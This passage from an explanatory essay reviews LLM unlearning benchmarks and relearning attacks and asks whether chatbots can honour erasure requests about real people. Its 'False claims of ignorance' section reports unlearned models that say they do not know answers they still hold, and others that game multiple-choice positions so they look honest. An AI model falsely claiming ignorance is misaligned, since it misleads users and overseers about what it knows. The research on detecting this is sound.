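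Scores have since risen a lot. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) train a small Llama model to become uncertain about each word of an answer it should forget, and stop increasing the uncertainty once it is high enough. They combine general usefulness and forgetting into a score from 0 to 1, and their method reached at least 0.80 for all three sizes of forget set. The reference model, retrained without the material to be forgotten, scored only 0.655 on the smallest set. No method can forget more completely than a model that never learned the material, so the score must also reward making true answers less likely than they would be for such a model.

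FAME extends the idea to 1,000 fictional actors and directors in five languages. Each person has 20 facts, including an address, a phone number and an email address. In one task the model has to forget a whole person, and in the other it has to forget some facts about people and keep the rest.

Savelli and colleagues measured how closely models' answers overlapped with the true ones. When the task was to forget a whole person, the three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 49.2 before unlearning, and the reference model scored 29.2. The reference score isn't zero because the answers repeat the name and much of the question. Refusal training lowered the Llama model's score to 32.4, closing 84% of the gap. When the task was to forget individual facts, the best method closed less than half of the gap. This is discouraging because a politician is more likely to want a chatbot to forget a single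 fact, such as an address, than an entire career.

Even the good result for whole people is weaker than it looks. Savelli and colleagues also tested whether a model's behaviour reveals if certain material was in its training data. The reference model scored 0.51, about the same as guessing, but the refusal-trained model scored 0.87.

### Tests with famous people

Fictional authors are added to a model in one short round of extra training, whereas information about a real celebrity is spread throughout the original training data. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests forgetting on 200 of the most popular people on Wikipedia. It supplies only the name of the person to forget, with no forget set or retain set. It also includes questions about closely related subjects, to measure damage to other knowledge. A model that forgets Stephen King should no longer be able to name the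 author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over 100 people, each forgotten separately. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with the right answers.

| Method | Questions about the person (lower is better) | Questions about related subjects (higher is better) |
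| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 67.4 |
| An instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 12.8 | 55.7 |

NPO cut the score for the person by about two-thirds and the score for related subjects by a fifth. The instruction, which changed no weights, suppressed the most but also damaged the related answers more than any other method in the table.

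Refusal training mainly changed how the model responded to questions and left most of the information in place. The model's score on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but when Jin and colleagues gave it fill-in-the-blank sentences, its score fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

The researchers had no forget set, so they had the original model write passages about each person and used those instead. With gradient ascent, these passages worked about as well as Wikipedia text and did less damage to answers to related questions, perhaps because they were closer to what the model had stored. Forgetting many people at once was much harder, and gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 people.

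A retain set gives only limited protection to knowledge of related subjects. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) repeats the RWKU test with newly generated forget and retain sets. In that test, NPO reduced the score for the person from 76.9 to 40.3 and the score for related subjects from 87.6 to 75.1. Adding a retain penalty raised the score for related subjects by only 1.4 points and weakened the forgetting, raising the score for the person by 6 points.

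#### Forgetting one chapter of a life

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the problem lies in the training data. Their benchmark, SUITE, covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, the legal arrangement that put others in charge of her affairs for 13 years. In the last two topics, the model has to forget sensitive facts about a person and keep everything else it knows about them.

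Each topic contains 25 facts. The test questions cover each fact directly, in reverse and indirectly, with many rewordings. An indirect question describes the topic without naming it, for example as "the disaster of January 1986". A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the answers reveals it. The retain set covers 16 levels of closeness, from other facts about the same subject to distant topics, along with unrelated questions that share words or sentence patterns with the forget set.

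Training on SUITE's more careful data improved nearly every method. NPO left 96% of the facts recoverable by at least one question when trained on narrower data about the Challenger disaster, compared with 12% when trained on SUITE's data. The exception was RMU, which still left every fact recoverable by at least one question.

RMU also appeared to target a word instead of a subject. After training on the narrower data, it disrupted answers whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, but not when "challenger" appeared in lower case. Similarly, the neuron for Troy also responded to Helen of Troy. If the same happened with "Marsh", fulfilling the dentist's request could damage answers about the champion cyclist who shares her name.

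The best method was the researchers' own, JensUn++. It trains the model to refuse even when the text already contains the start of the true answer, and it keeps the model's answers on the retain set close to the original ones. After a small Llama model unlearned the four topics in sequence, the share of facts that at least one question could bring out fell from 95% to 3%. Questions in other languages and attempts to trick the model raised these rates by at most two percentage points for any method or model tested.

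The remaining damage was mostly to the closest facts, which for Jobs were other facts about him. Accuracy on these facts fell from 44.0% to 38.7% in Llama and from 38.7% to 29.3% in a small Mistral model, relative drops of 12% and 24%. This is the best result so far for a request to forget part of a person's life, but the tests used small models and very well-documented celebrities.

### Scores that reward nonsense

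A model can get an excellent forgetting score by producing nonsense. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model unlearned with gradient ascent answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". The usual measures gave the reply zero, the best possible score, because it had nothing in common with the true answer. In SUITE, the method with the second-best forgetting rate in Llama produced gibberish in 77% of its replies.

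The opposite error, mistaking a reworded answer for forgetting, is harder to notice. Another unlearned model was asked which language a fictional author writes in and replied, "She mainly writes in English," which was the fact it was supposed to forget. The overlap score still fell from 1.00 to 0.20 because the wording had changed.

Li and colleagues say this happens because a model's probabilities must add up to one. When training lowers the probability of one sentence, that probability tends to shift to sentences that were already likely, which often mean the same thing. Their method therefore also lowers the probability of the model's most confident answers, and in their tests it made the model forget more thoroughly.

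For a real person, a fluent wrong answer may be worse than either. In a SUITE example about Spears's crisis in 2007, two older unlearning methods produced invented sexual scandals instead of the true answer. One might expect this if unlearning removes a fact but the model still recognises the name, since recognition can switch off its tendency to decline to answer. The false answer could then give the person grounds for a defamation complaint, even if the unlearning was meant to protect their privacy.

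### Working the answer out from other facts

A model that forgets where Marsh works can still infer her employer if it links her to her colleague Reed, and Reed to his employer. Similarly, a model that has lost the direct link between Obama and his wife could still identify her through their daughter Sasha. If that route fails, it could use their other daughter, or the fact that his wife was First Lady while he was president.

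*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) presented a method for finding and cutting such routes, tested on characters from the Harry Potter books with two models of about 30 billion parameters. The method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target and checks whether each chain supports it. A chain is only as strong as the fact in it with the lowest model confidence, so removing one fact is enough to break it. The method gives each fact a weight that rises with the model's confidence in it, then chooses the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain it found.

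The results below are for Gemma 4 with NPO and a retain set. The first score is 0 if the supporting chains are as strong as before and 1 if they are all broken. The second is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

| What the model had to forget | Chains broken | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target facts only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| The targets and every supporting fact found | 0.999 | 19.6% |
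| The targets and the cheapest set of links | 0.583 | 84.4% |

Making a model forget everything that supports a fact works, but it also destroys most of the surrounding knowledge. Cutting only selected links is a clear improvement. It did better in Qwen3.5, where it broke 88.3% of the chains and left 89.1% of neighbouring answers unchanged. Cutting links became less effective as the number of target facts grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods in Qwen, the share of chains broken fell from 99% for 50 facts to 73% for 200.

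Wang and colleagues chose the facts with the most supporting chains, so these are hard cases. Family relationships among famous people would be similarly hard, but a private phone number is different because hardly any other facts imply it.

### What comes back after more training

Companies keep training their models, and anyone can retrain an open one. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier tests in which more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten material returned after brief retraining. It also cites evidence that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning.

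If a model recalls a forgotten fact after being retrained on text that contains it, this is weak evidence that the weights had kept the fact, since the model may have learned it again. *RepSelect* (2026) describes a test on ten of RWKU's celebrities that retrains the model on only half of the passages about them. If the model then recalls facts found only in the other half, its weights must have kept some trace of them.

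The quick return of the material suggests that many methods block access to it and leave much of it in place. Suppressing the Obama neuron may likewise leave the facts in later layers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* argues that the material returns because standard methods mostly change the strongest patterns in a model's activations, which retraining easily restores. Its proposed method also changes weaker patterns, and those changes largely survived retraining.

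JensUn++ also held up comparatively well. In SUITE, when the models had unlearned the four topics together, it had the lowest rate of recovered facts after retraining in all three models. When they unlearned the topics one at a time, Llama's answers still contained nothing about the first three after training on the fourth. This is progress, but a model that resists one kind of retraining may not resist another.

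### False claims of ignorance

A model that refuses to answer a question hasn't necessarily forgotten the answer. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on questions about hazardous biology. One refusal-trained model often said that it didn't know the answer, but still picked the right one in multiple-choice tests. Another model, which had lost most of the material before its refusal training, declined 63% of questions. When the researchers asked again, it declined both times for only 26%.

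The researchers also found that some models had learned to avoid the first four answer positions in the multiple-choice questions. When "I don't know" was added as a fifth option, these models chose it very often, which looked like an honest admission. They chose an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California about as often when it replaced "I don't know". When the added option moved around at random, they picked it at roughly the rate of chance.

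Gu and colleagues' own method steers the model's activations for forgotten topics towards the pattern they show when it declines for lack of information. In the best version, the model declined 64% of questions the first time they were asked and 63% both times. Its refusals were far more stable, but it still attempted more than a third of the questions.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should refuse to answer questions about a person it has been made to forget. Lu and colleagues object that a distinctive refusal reveals who asked for erasure, and Savelli and colleagues call it a telltale sign that the model once had the information. Peleg and colleagues think a clear refusal is the only acceptable behaviour, because the alternatives are gibberish and made-up answers.

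For real people, refusal seems the better choice in most cases. A made-up date of birth for Max Schrems would meet the strict definition, but that is exactly what he complained about. The privacy objection is also weaker for private people, as long as the model uses the same refusal for every name it doesn't recognise, because a refusal about Marsh would then look like any other. A refusal about a senator would still stand out, because people expect a chatbot to have heard of her.

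### An address, a conviction and a voting record

The benchmarks measure whether a model can forget something, but whether it should is debatable, even for SUITE's examples. Steve Jobs's health mattered to Apple shareholders. Spears's conservatorship led to a public debate about the law, and a chatbot that forgot the whole episode would also forget that she criticised the arrangement in court.

A public figure's home address is the easiest information to justify removing from a model. Voters rarely need it to judge a politician, and someone could use it to harm them. The address can matter, for example in a dispute over whether a candidate lives in the district, but a journalist can investigate that without a chatbot. An address is also comparatively well suited to unlearning, because it has one correct form and few other facts imply it.

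Whether someone has a good claim to have a past conviction forgotten depends on the details. In 2018 the High Court in London ruled on two businessmen who wanted Google to remove search results about their old convictions. The court ruled against one, who had served time for a conspiracy involving false accounts, was still in business and had shown no remorse. It ruled for the other, who had shown remorse and whose offence the judge considered of little relevance to his current work. A politician convicted of bribery would have a much weaker claim than either man, particularly while running for office, but her claim would be stronger if her conviction were for shoplifting at 18.

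A legislator's voting record should stay in the model. Votes are public acts, and people need them to hold legislators to account. A model that unlearned them would still associate the legislator with her party, so it could predict most of her votes correctly. It would be wrong mainly about the votes where she broke with her party, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

These examples suggest that the facts with the strongest case for erasure are often the easiest to remove, because few documents repeat them. Private people who become briefly notorious are an exception. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for example, has a strong claim to be left alone but now appears in many news articles.

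Erasing a fact from a model also hides it more thoroughly than removing a link from a search engine. When a search engine drops a link, the article stays online and other searches can lead to it. Chatbot users cannot see that someone had a fact removed, and the damage to related answers could affect people who never made a request. If a minister had a corruption case erased, the model might also lose facts about the officials who exposed it. These are good reasons not to leave such decisions to the company and the person asking.

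### Could a company honour an erasure request?

A company with an ordinary large model can't show that it has honoured a request in the strict sense, because it has no retrained model to compare with. The law may not require that much. Under the European Data Protection Board's test, a model is anonymous if no one could obtain a person's data from it by reasonable means, which is closer to the loose sense. But retraining an open model costs so little that a regulator might well count it as a reasonable means, so a model that only refuses to give the data would be unlikely to pass. No regulator seems to have decided whether suppressing a fact counts as erasing it.

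In the loose sense, the best current methods could probably make a small model stop revealing a short list of facts about one well-known person, though it would also lose some other facts about that person. The tests are much less informative about the people most likely to ask to be forgotten. RWKU has the model write its own forget set, which works for Stephen King, but a model asked to write about Ellen Marsh might invent a biography. The unlearning would then target facts that were never in the model. Marsh could supply the real facts herself, but she would have to hand over the address she wants removed, and the company would have to train on it.

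The number of removal requests is another obstacle. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' method stayed stable through four successive removals of news articles, while the strongest competing method collapsed. A popular chatbot could receive thousands of requests, and nobody has published a comparable test on that scale.

A company that takes a request seriously would therefore need to combine several measures. An output filter can hide the address the same day. Unlearning adds some protection if the filter fails, and it matters more for an open model, which people can run without the company's filter. Before training the next model, the company can search its data for the address and delete what it finds, which comes closest to forgetting in the strict sense. None of these measures would affect copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.
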